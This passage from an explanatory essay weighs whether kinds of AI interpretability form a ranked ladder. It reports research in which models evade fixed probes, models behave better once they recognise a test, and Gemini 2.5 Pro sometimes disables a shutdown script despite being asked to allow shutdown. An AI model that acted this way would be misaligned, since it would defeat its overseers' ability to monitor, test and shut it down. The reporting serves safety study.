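The last two levels also cast doubt on some of the earlier ones. If the lender's tools work only on non-deceptive models and find no trace of pregnancy, the lender needs to know that its model isn't deceptive before it can rely on that result. The inspection and training process tools of levels 4 and 5 can't establish this. The tools of level 6 might, if they can enforce the absence of something that deception requires.

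### How firm the order is

Hubinger says that he will probably be wrong in various ways. He presents each level as something researchers either have or lack, but expects them to solve parts of different levels in different orders. He even recommends working directly on level 4 through auditing games, in which a person must find out what is wrong with a model. He still maintains that progress on the lower levels will speed up work on the levels that depend on them, which is a weaker claim than the arrows suggest and much harder to refute.

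He also leaves out what he calls architectural transparency, which means designing a network to be easier to understand. He considers it important but doesn't expect it to be enough. Researchers have continued to try it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, for example, describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections to trace. Such a model might make several levels easier to reach at once, a possibility the tree doesn't include.

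The most wide-ranging objections came from a commenter on the post, who wanted to call best-case and worst-case transparency "partial" and "comprehensive". Those names fit the definitions better, since the difference lies in how much of the model an answer has to cover. The commenter also disputed two of the arrows. The first runs from understanding training to building tools that survive it, which the commenter thought calls for a fundamentally different approach. The second runs from understanding parts to understanding the whole. The commenter argued that researchers first need a way to find chunks of a network that interact with the rest only through some limited channel, so that they can rule out all other interactions, and that studying one part after another wouldn't provide this. Hubinger replied that he would be very happy if his post provoked such disagreement, and encouraged people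 to build their own trees for comparison.

Another commenter asked whether researchers could go straight from level 1 to level 4 by training a helper network to imitate human interpreters and running it over the entire model. That would work if every part were about equally hard to interpret and people lacked only the time. The commenter doubted this, because a helper that learned from the easy parts might fail on the hard ones. Someone else asked whether level 8 demands more than safety requires, since developers could prevent deception instead of undoing it. Hubinger agreed and said they should need only level 6.

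He has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model because he suspects that the only real chance of understanding such a model is to watch it develop, while its plans to evade detection are still visible. A commenter also pointed out that this shows, at most, that understanding training would be enough, not that it is the only way.

Perhaps the most awkward objection to a single tree is that models keep changing. One commenter suggested that researchers could probably reach level 6 soon for small image classifiers, but that this might not help with language models, and that success with today's language models might not carry over to whatever replaces them. In that case, researchers would have to work through the levels again for each new kind of model.

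### How far research had got by late 2026

Work on individual parts has advanced most, though people disagree about how far. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a post by Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire. Cammarata argued that networks are more orderly than they look and that researchers have been misreading them. In an early image-recognition model, a neuron that responded to both cars and cats turned out to respond to a V shape found in both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

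Hilton's organisation, ARC, has studied how hard it is to understand a very small network completely. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers could deduce from the weights alone that one network with 10 parameters makes about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The largest network they think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. After a lot of work on another with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, they can say roughly what five of the neurons compute. But they can't use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as they could by running it on random examples with the same computing power. ARC would consider doing so a major breakthrough. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described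 such models as remarkably challenging to interpret in full.

ARC's standard is stricter than Hubinger's first level, which requires only an account of most of the important parts. Still, the 432-parameter network shows that a good account of some parts can explain little about the whole.

Researchers can now partly predict what a dataset will teach a model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. They used sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. In a widely used open dataset, they found signs that it would teach undesirable behaviour, and the model trained on it did become easier to jailbreak. To test ways of preventing this kind of learning, they altered the training data for 5% of prompts to teach traits such as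 overconfidence. The model picked up each trait, and interventions during training substantially reduced it, though deleting the offending words worked less well for diffuse traits. This is progress towards level 2, but it connects the data to the resulting behaviour without explaining most of the changes in between.

The clearest change since 2022 is on level 3. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with probes as the only signal of what to avoid. When the probes stayed fixed, the models evaded them. The penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty under pressure, the score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe.

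The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models. These distinguished harmful from harmless text about as well as probes on the original models did, so the training had not made harmfulness undetectable. This matters because many safety researchers oppose any training on interpretability tools, which they want to keep as an independent check. Some worry especially that repeatedly updating the probes might eventually produce a model on which no probe works. An earlier study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), found that probes remained usable when the model learned from preferences between answers, but that training it to imitate example texts led to partial evasion of the probes.

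These results fall short of Hubinger's third level, which covers most of the properties that researchers can identify in a part. The models were small, and the researchers leave open whether the method would still work under stronger optimisation. As a side effect, the models trained against harmfulness almost never refused a harmful request outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and many other answers were garbled. The probes had penalised harmful text but did not specify what a good answer would be.

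The updated probes also mildly support the commenter who doubted the arrow from level 2 to level 3. Hubinger expected robust tools to come from understanding each change that training makes, but the researchers refitted their probes after each change without needing to know why it had happened. Refitting may stop working, however, on properties that are harder to detect.

Worst-case transparency is still a goal. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose pursuing it with renormalisation, which physicists use to work out which fine details they can ignore when describing a system at a larger scale. Applied to a network, it might put a limit on how much the parts left out of an explanation could matter. The lender could use such a limit to rule out hidden knowledge of pregnancy without examining every neuron. But the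 paper is a research agenda, and its authors acknowledge that the result may be diagnostics instead of guarantees. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for deceptive models, and auditing exercises have given mixed results.

Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to understand whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss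 more. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved.

An investigation of this kind concerns one episode, and best-case tools may be enough for it. Monitoring a model in use is more demanding because it also has to catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for.

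## The view that the types are different tools

Someone investigating one incident needs different things from interpretability than someone monitoring a model in use, and it isn't obvious that either needs more interpretability than the other. For reasons like this, many researchers reject a single scale of interpretability. Some hold that the types help different people answer different questions. Others judge each tool only by how well it does a given job, whatever its type.

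### Several questions under one name

Lipton reached his view in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* by asking why people want interpretability, and he found several reasons. Some people want to trust a model, and some hope it will suggest causes that scientists can test. Others worry that it will fail when conditions change, want information to help them make their own decisions, or need to check that the model's decisions are fair.

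No single property serves all of these needs. Lipton illustrates the need for information with a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the answer with what she knows herself. Explanation by example can give people useful detail that they can combine with their own knowledge, without revealing how a model works. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation whose claims can be checked, and a way to get the decision changed if they are false. The lender's staff might be satisfied with a list of similar past applicants, but the rejected applicant needs to know that the formula counted three late payments, so that she can object if there was only one.

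For the same reason, Lipton rejects the popular claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but to predict as well as a network they often need heavily engineered inputs, while the network can use raw or lightly processed ones that people recognise. Networks also learn internal representations that people can visualise or group, which helps with some post-hoc explanations. Lipton's own definition of decomposability weakens the point about inputs, because it also requires every parameter to have a meaning, and a deep network's parameters usually have none. Still, someone choosing between the two models may have to give up one kind of interpretability to get another.

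Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first. Researchers can demonstrate transparency directly, but for a post-hoc explanation they should state its purpose and show that it serves that purpose. He considers post-hoc explanations riskier because one that developers have tuned to satisfy people may mislead them. Similarly, universities have disguised discrimination by attributing admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality".

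Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that even a very complex network is already explainable, because a longer and more complicated explanation is still an explanation, though it is harder to understand. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that people understand better. They sort interpretations by three distinctions: total or partial, global or local, and approximative or isomorphic (roughly, whether the new explanation simplifies the old one or preserves its structure). For example, the lender could give one applicant a counterfactual, which is local but exactly true, or fit a simple rule to all its decisions, which is global but approximate. To rank the two, the lender would first have to decide whether coverage or accuracy matters more.

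### A partial order

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, searched ten years of conference papers in four fields, including computer vision and cognitive science, for words such as "explain". Some researchers used these words when they wanted to know how a system works. Others wanted to know how a system got from a particular input to its output. Doran and colleagues turned the two uses into two kinds of system:

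- In an **interpretable** system, users can study and understand how the system maps inputs to outputs mathematically. The lender's formula is an example.
- A **comprehensible** system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or images, that help users connect the output to the input. For instance, it might label a photo and list the objects in it, and the user would notice that they are things often found together in a factory.

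Both are improvements on an opaque system, but neither ranks above the other:

opaque < interpretable

opaque < comprehensible

This is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. A comprehensible system can be entirely opaque inside, and an interpretable one may give its users only a number.

Doran and colleagues compare the two kinds to the ways a doctor explains a diagnosis. The doctor tells a patient about a few high-level signs that the tests revealed, but shows colleagues the technical steps from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis so that they can check them. The doctor may deliberately leave the patient's version incomplete. It may build on the patient's preconceptions, even if these are not quite accurate, or omit worrying details that don't affect the treatment.

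A defender of levels could answer that the doctor can give the patient's version only because she knows the technical one, and that someone who knew only the patient's version couldn't reconstruct the technical one. That is true of the doctor, but a comprehensible system doesn't have to contain any technical account that people can follow. The doctor also needs to know something about the patient that the technical account doesn't include.

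Doran and colleagues do rank one kind of system above both interpretable and comprehensible systems. Those two kinds leave the user to work out the explanation, so analysts with different backgrounds may arrive at different ones. A "truly explainable" system would do this reasoning itself, by combining its symbols with a store of knowledge about the subject. It isn't clear that such a system would deserve the top rank. Suppose the lender's language model rejects someone and outputs "irregular income". A reasoning program could add that people with irregular incomes default more often and produce a complete argument, even if the network had reacted to purchases of prenatal vitamins.

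### What the audience brings

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, apply a similar argument to built-in interpretability. They consider transparency necessary for understanding a model but not sufficient. Calling a model transparent assumes an observer who can follow it, and usually one with technical training and knowledge of the field. They place models on a spectrum of opaqueness, but a model's position on it depends on who is looking and for what purpose. They use a definition from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

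Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)

People understand a model when they, or a program working for them, reason about what is visible in it, given their background and the situation.

Suppose the lender uses a decision tree with thousands of branches. Anyone may inspect it, but it is too large to understand as a whole. A program can search the tree for two neighbouring endpoints, one leading to acceptance and one to rejection, and report the question that separates them. This gives the applicant a short counterfactual. The explanation is post-hoc by the usual definition, because a separate program produces it after training, but it comes directly from the model's structure and is certain to be true. If the lender instead fitted a linear model with five weights to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes to represent its input, the model would be small and fully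 visible. Even so, nobody could say what its five inputs meant.

Sokol and Vogt conclude that the line between built-in and post-hoc methods depends more on where an explanation's information comes from than on when someone produces it. An explanation drawn directly from a transparent model is truthful even if a separate program extracts it, but one that relies on a surrogate model or a different representation of the data may not be.

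They agree with Rudin that, for medicine and other high-stakes uses, developers should constrain a model's form to suit the field, so they don't treat all methods as equally good. But they object that this mainly serves engineers and experts, and that patients or applicants may not understand anything without further processing. They therefore require a minimum of transparency but don't rank methods in a fixed order above that minimum.

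### Neither type guarantees faithfulness

Faithfulness is one of the main reasons for ranking built-in interpretability above post-hoc explanation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that neither type can guarantee faithfulness.

Built-in methods often constrain only part of a model. In older language networks, attention weights show exactly how much each position in the text contributes to a weighted sum. But the values at those positions come from a recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence and can mix information or move it between positions, so a high weight on the word "debt" doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered. Neural module networks have a similar weakness. They answer a question by assembling a readable program such as "find-max-num(filter(find()))", but each step is a black-box network, and there is little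 guarantee that the one called "filter" performs that function.

The record of post-hoc methods is no better. Attribution methods that researchers have presented as faithful often disagree with each other, and some theoretical results suggest that faithful post-hoc attributions may be impossible. In some experiments, probes found linguistic properties in untrained networks about as well as in trained ones. Madsen and colleagues write that researchers keep proposing new explanation methods and then debunking them.

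One alternative is to train models so that people can easily measure the faithfulness of an explanation. A common test deletes the inputs that the explanation calls important and checks whether the prediction changes. But if the model wasn't trained on incomplete inputs, its prediction may change just because something is missing. Training the model on inputs with random gaps as well makes the test much more meaningful. Researchers have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. The resulting models don't fit either type, because developers prepared them for explanation without restricting their architecture.

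The case against built-in methods is mostly about neural networks with one readable part. It doesn't apply to the lender's formula, which is readable in full. Madsen and colleagues accept that linear regression can count as having built-in interpretability, and they would praise a company for choosing a model because it is interpretable, provided the company also measured faithfulness. They largely set such models aside because they believe simple models can't compete on performance, which Rudin disputes.

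### Tools judged by their work

If people can't tell from a method's type whether to believe it, they could ignore types and look at results. Stephen Casper's *EIS II* (2023), part of a series on interpretability from an engineer's perspective, makes this case with a parable. In 2015, users found that a Google image classifier often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix it. Alice works out in great detail which neurons and weights process the relevant faces and bodies, and publishes a paper with five kinds of evidence. When someone edits the model based on her hypothesis, it starts to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, sees that the training data contains very few images of Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining the model, which mostly works.

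Casper concludes that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible with other techniques" for describing, evaluating and debugging models. A test score, an input that makes the model fail, a bias in the dataset and a circuit are all information that may help someone do something. He objects to grading some of them more leniently because they are more interesting. He also quotes the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that a focus on interpretability treats one possible solution as the problem.

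The lender, for example, wants pregnancy to have no effect on its decisions. It could look for a representation of pregnancy inside the network, delete pharmacy purchases from the bank statements, or compare decisions on pairs of statements that differ only in those purchases. Casper would judge all three options by the same standard.

Casper made up the outcome of the parable, so it illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. More importantly, Alice and Bob both start with a fault that users have already found, so Bob knows what to look for in the data. The researchers on the pneumonia project were worried about faults that nobody had found yet.

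Some people think mechanistic interpretability deserves separate treatment because it might catch a model hiding its intentions. Casper replies that AI could do immense harm in many ways that involve no deception, and that mechanistic tools aren't uniquely useful against deception. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, takes a similar position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He writes that the problems of interpretability don't seem qualitatively easier than those of black-box tests, and recommends using both.

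Another reader compared interpretability with electric cars. Early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and for years people judged the two separately. Engineers who applied Casper's standard might have dropped electric cars too soon.

### The pragmatic programme

Nanda and colleagues turned this attitude into a way of choosing research, and they credit Casper among others with making many of the points earlier. Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that went with this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering,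 although researchers had put a lot of effort into them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the subtracted direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, which could have caused some of the 8%, but they say researchers should check for this.

They recommend that researchers start from a "North Star", a real goal that matters for safety, and then choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

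The team regrets not having done this with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. It measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from testing concrete predictions. For instance, it expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team kept using them for that purpose but gave them lower priority overall.

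Another investigation needed no access to the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would shut down when it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This explanation may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

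Nanda and colleagues now sort methods by two independent questions: whether they use a model's internals and whether they aim at understanding.

| | Aims at understanding | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Reverse-engineering a network | Steering a model, or monitoring it for misuse with a probe |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Reading written reasoning, or making the model continue from "My secret plan is" | Most ordinary machine learning |

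The team used to work only in the top-left cell and now works in every cell except the bottom-right one. It found that using a model's internals doesn't make research inherently more rigorous.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a related standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They would judge interpretability by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

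### Objections to the pragmatic programme

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that the programme mixes two standards of success, understanding a model and improving some metric. Researchers who work with internals have to beat black-box methods while carrying extra burdens that those methods don't have. The projects that survive are the ones that improved the metric, and eventually nobody checks separately whether they improved understanding. The post's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of the activations led to a description, and that the description may include things that aren't there. The post argues that such a method could fail by both standards, and recommends that researchers commit to one.

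Nanda and colleagues' partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In an auditing game, for example, researchers may have to discover a model's hidden goal. Making a simple prediction about what an intervention will do can also be such a test. But the pressure the post describes remains. The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no early signs that it is.

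A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The field has smaller examples of its own. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts lists cases in which interpretability led to better models, including the discovery of induction heads, which later helped researchers design alternatives to transformers. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work might produce the most important insights, and they want some researchers to continue it, but they think too many already prefer it.

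Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal they gave up, understanding networks completely. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment reveals a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading. With a proper debugger, programmers discover that they had been making several wrong assumptions. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

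Gao denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models trained to be sparse. But he says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures.

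One commenter replied that complete understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even being certain of one answer, the commenter argued, would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would settle for good but imperfect arguments, the commenter couldn't see how his programme differed from the pragmatic one. Another commenter thought the two differed in how far they could go, since a deeper understanding might hold up better once developers optimise against what they see inside a model.

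Joshi and colleagues question the proxy tasks. A tool's success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if researchers can rule out ways of succeeding on the proxy that would fail on the goal. Suppose the lender tests a tool on networks it has trained to recognise pregnancy from vitamin purchases. The tool might get a perfect score by detecting vitamin purchases, and then miss a network that recognises pregnancy from payments to a clinic.

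Nanda and colleagues recognize this danger, warning that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching statements like "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, and testing on different data. They took the disappointing result with autoencoder classifiers as a reason to invest less in autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues instead think it showed that the training data had never been varied enough to determine which features should carry over, and that researchers could have predicted the failure by stating their assumptions beforehand.

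## Whether the order holds when it is made precise

Joshi and colleagues' advice to state assumptions beforehand also applies to the claim that the types of interpretability are levels. If each level contains the ones below it, every simulatable model must be decomposable and every decomposable model must be algorithmically transparent, so a single counterexample to either rule would show that the levels are not nested this way.

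### Three models that each lack one property

Suppose the lender buys three yes-or-no facts about each applicant from a data broker, which labels them only as factors 17, 42 and 96. The lender's new rule gives two points for factor 17 and one for each of the others, and rejects anyone with three or more points. A person can easily apply this rule by hand, but nobody outside the broker knows what the inputs are, so the rule is simulatable without being decomposable.

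A defender of the levels could reply that simulatability involves more than arithmetic, since Lipton also describes it as contemplating the entire model at once. A person probably can't contemplate a rule whose inputs mean nothing to them.

Conversely, an additive model with 1,000 named inputs, each with its own weight, is decomposable but too large to simulate, like the lender's formula with 63 terms. Reading out the weights at one a second would take almost 17 minutes, before adding anything up. The nested scheme allows for models that are decomposable but can't be simulated.

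The last model is a small decision tree with a few plain questions. Programs often grow such trees greedily. They choose the question that best separates repaid loans from defaults, then the best question for each resulting group, and never revise earlier choices. Suppose borrowers default if they have a mortgage or a car loan but not both, and repay otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, asking about either loan alone leaves a 50% default rate in both groups, so neither question improves the program's predictions. A greedy program may start instead with something irrelevant that happens to correlate with default in the lender's records, such as the day of the week, even though a tree that asked about both loans would classify every borrower correctly.

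The resulting tree may be easy to read and follow by hand, but it is not guaranteed to be the best tree or the only good one, so it lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent (Lipton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three anonymous inputs, with weights from a method that has a unique solution | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1,000 named inputs, with weights from the same method | No | Yes | Yes |
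| Small tree with named inputs, grown greedily | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model has two of the properties and lacks the third, so no two of Lipton's kinds of transparency guarantee the remaining one.

### Two meanings of algorithmic transparency

The tree is an exception only under Lipton's definition of algorithmic transparency, which concerns training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it by whether the user can follow the model from an input to its output. Anyone who can trace the small tree by hand can do that, however the lender obtained it. Under this definition, a simulatable model is almost automatically algorithmically transparent.

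They also deal with the broker's rule by making decomposability a condition of simulatability. The rule then drops to the lowest level, alongside formulas so complicated that only a statistician can analyse them, and the scheme has no way to record that an applicant can work out the rule in her head.

Their argument from the error surface of linear models mixes the two meanings. They write that understanding this surface lets people know how the model will act in every situation. But the surface only helps the lender know whether it has found the best weights. How the model treats an applicant depends only on its final weights, so every decision would be the same if the lender had picked those weights at random.

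The nesting holds under the later meaning, but mostly because of how the terms are defined.

Rankings by type of model also ignore size. Lipton remarks that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. For example, a full tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep contains more than a million questions, while a network with ten inputs, one layer of three neurons and one output has 37 parameters. A person could copy out the whole network, but not the tree. For a single prediction, though, the tree may be easier to follow, since it takes 20 answers, while the network takes 33 multiplications and some additions. Lipton's two versions of simulatability therefore rank these models in opposite orders. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' table gives multi-layer networks a cross at every level, regardless of size.

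### Three questions about one decision

People will disagree about what counts as a reasonable amount of work for a person. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measured the work for a computer instead. They compared how hard it is to answer three questions about a decision for different types of model. One type is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it for the first type belongs to an easier class of computational problem. All three questions are post-hoc, so in this framework a model counts as interpretable if its decisions are easy to explain after training.

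Suppose the lender switches to a card with four yes-or-no entries. A steady job is worth 3 points, savings 2, a clean payment record 2 and a guarantor 1, and the lender accepts anyone with at least 5. This card is a perceptron with the points as its weights and a threshold of 5. An applicant with all four gets 8 points, so the lender accepts her.

- **What is the smallest number of changes that would flip the decision?** Two. Losing any one entry leaves her with at least 5 points, but without the job and the savings she would have 3.
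- **What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision?** Two again. The job and the savings are worth 5 points, so the lender would accept her whatever the other entries were. No single entry is enough. Researchers call a set like this a sufficient reason.
- **If we fix some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest keep the decision the same?** Fix only the job. The other three entries can take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the lender rejects her only if she has neither savings nor a clean record, with or without a guarantor. That leaves 6 of 8.

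For a perceptron, a program can answer the first two questions by ranking the inputs by how much each one supports the current decision, then taking them from the top until the decision flips or is certain. This works because an input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs.

Sorting doesn't help with the third question, where the program has to count the combinations that reach the threshold. With 50 free entries, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

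### Where the order holds

In the table below, a "fast" problem is one solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no such method exists. For a coNP-complete problem, anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample instead. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can be hard. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and researchers believe they are harder than all the others here.

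Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons with multilayer networks and with free binary decision diagrams. These are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin; no path tests the same input twice. The table includes a fourth question they added to refine the analysis.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the output | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
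| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees it | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set guarantees it | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions that keep it | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams are easier than networks on every question. Perceptrons are easier than networks on three questions and equally hard on counting. So the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks largely holds.

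Trees and perceptrons have no fixed order. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast for a perceptron but NP-complete for a tree, even though checking any one set is easy for both. To check a set on a tree, a program deletes the branches that the known answers rule out and sees whether the remaining endpoints agree. But there can be exponentially many sets to check, and no simple ranking of the inputs finds the best one, because how much an input matters depends on the branch. Counting is easier for the tree, since each endpoint covers a separate group of cases and a program can just add up the group sizes. The result is a partial order, like the one Doran and colleagues proposed, with trees and linear models both above networks (apart from the tie on counting) and neither above the other.

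Counting is easier for perceptrons than their tie with multilayer networks suggests. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tally how many combinations give each total. On the lender's card with the job fixed, the remaining weights of 2, 2 and 1 give totals of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 ways respectively. She needs at least 2 more points, and 6 of the 8 combinations reach that. For 50 entries worth up to 10 points each, the tally has at most 501 rows. The number of possible totals becomes unmanageable only when the weights have very many digits, and even then a program can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neither shortcut works for multilayer networks.

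Barceló and colleagues also tried to separate shallow networks from deep ones, using a finer classification because the ordinary complexity classes don't distinguish them. If a further unproved assumption about that classification holds, finding the fewest changes is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. The result applies to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

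### One decision or every decision

These results concern one applicant at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies similar questions about a model's behaviour on all possible cases. A set of inputs is globally sufficient if knowing their values settles the output for every applicant.

On the lender's card, the job and savings entries were enough to determine the decision for one applicant, but the only globally sufficient set contains all four entries. Even the guarantor's single point can change the decision for someone with savings and a clean record but no job.

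Suppose the lender changes the weights to 3, 3, 3 and 1 and keeps the threshold at 5. Without the guarantor, an applicant can have 0, 3, 6 or 9 points, so the guarantor's one point never raises her total from below 5 to 5 and never changes a decision. An applicant who read the published weights would reasonably but wrongly conclude that finding a guarantor might help her. Every part of this model has a plain meaning, but the parts don't directly show how the whole model behaves.

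Discovering this on a longer card requires working out whether any combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold. This is closely related to subset-sum, a standard hard problem that Bassan and colleagues used in their proof. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a perceptron is therefore fast for one decision but coNP-complete for all decisions at once.

For trees, by contrast, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for one decision but fast for all decisions. The problem also gets easier for networks, going from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete. This is because a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal explanations. If a card has 20 one-point entries and a threshold of 10, any ten entries are enough for an applicant who has all 20, which gives 184,756 equally small sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues proved that there is always exactly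 one minimal globally sufficient set. A program can find it by deleting inputs one at a time, in any order, as long as it can check whether the remaining inputs are still sufficient.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is harder for a tree than for a perceptron, but finding one set of features that suffices for all decisions is easier for a tree. This global problem is coNP-complete for both perceptrons and networks, so here perceptrons are no longer easier to explain than networks.

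Explaining a network's behavior as a whole is not always easier than explaining one of its decisions. An input is necessary for a decision if changing it alone would flip the output. Checking this for one applicant takes only one extra run of the network, but checking that an input is necessary for every possible applicant is coNP-complete.

Globally sufficient sets often include nearly all the inputs, as the lender's card shows, which is a drawback in practice. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore studied a weaker requirement, that the inputs in the set settle the output with some chosen probability, such as 95%.

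For single decisions, this creates a new difficulty, because knowing more about an applicant can make the actual decision look less likely. Consider an applicant with everything on the original card except a guarantor. She has 7 points, and the lender accepts her. Of the 16 ways to fill in the card, 7 lead to acceptance. If we fix the guarantor entry at its true value, "no", the share falls to 3 out of 8. A program that deletes inputs from an explanation one at a time can therefore go wrong, because the explanation may fail after one deletion but become valid again after a second.

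Fixing another input never lowers the probability averaged over all applicants. Bassan and colleagues used this to prove that a program can quickly find a global set from which no input can be dropped, even for a neural network, if it measures the probabilities on a fixed dataset. The corresponding problem for one decision is NP-hard, even for decision trees. The guarantee for networks covers only the cases in that dataset, and the set found isn't necessarily the smallest one, although the researchers also proved that a program can get within a constant factor of the smallest.

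### Combining readable parts

Additive models are a good test of decomposability because each input has a separate curve that people can plot and inspect. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that how hard these models are to explain depends on the kind of input as well as the kind of curve.

The sorting method from the perceptron still works if the program can find each curve's highest and lowest values. If the lender records income in ten bands, the program can try all ten, whatever produced the curve. If income can be any number, the program can calculate the extremes of a spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces. But if a small neural network or a collection of trees computes the curve, finding its highest point can be intractable. The fewest changes and the smallest sufficient reason are then hard to find, even though the model is a plain sum of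 one curve per input.

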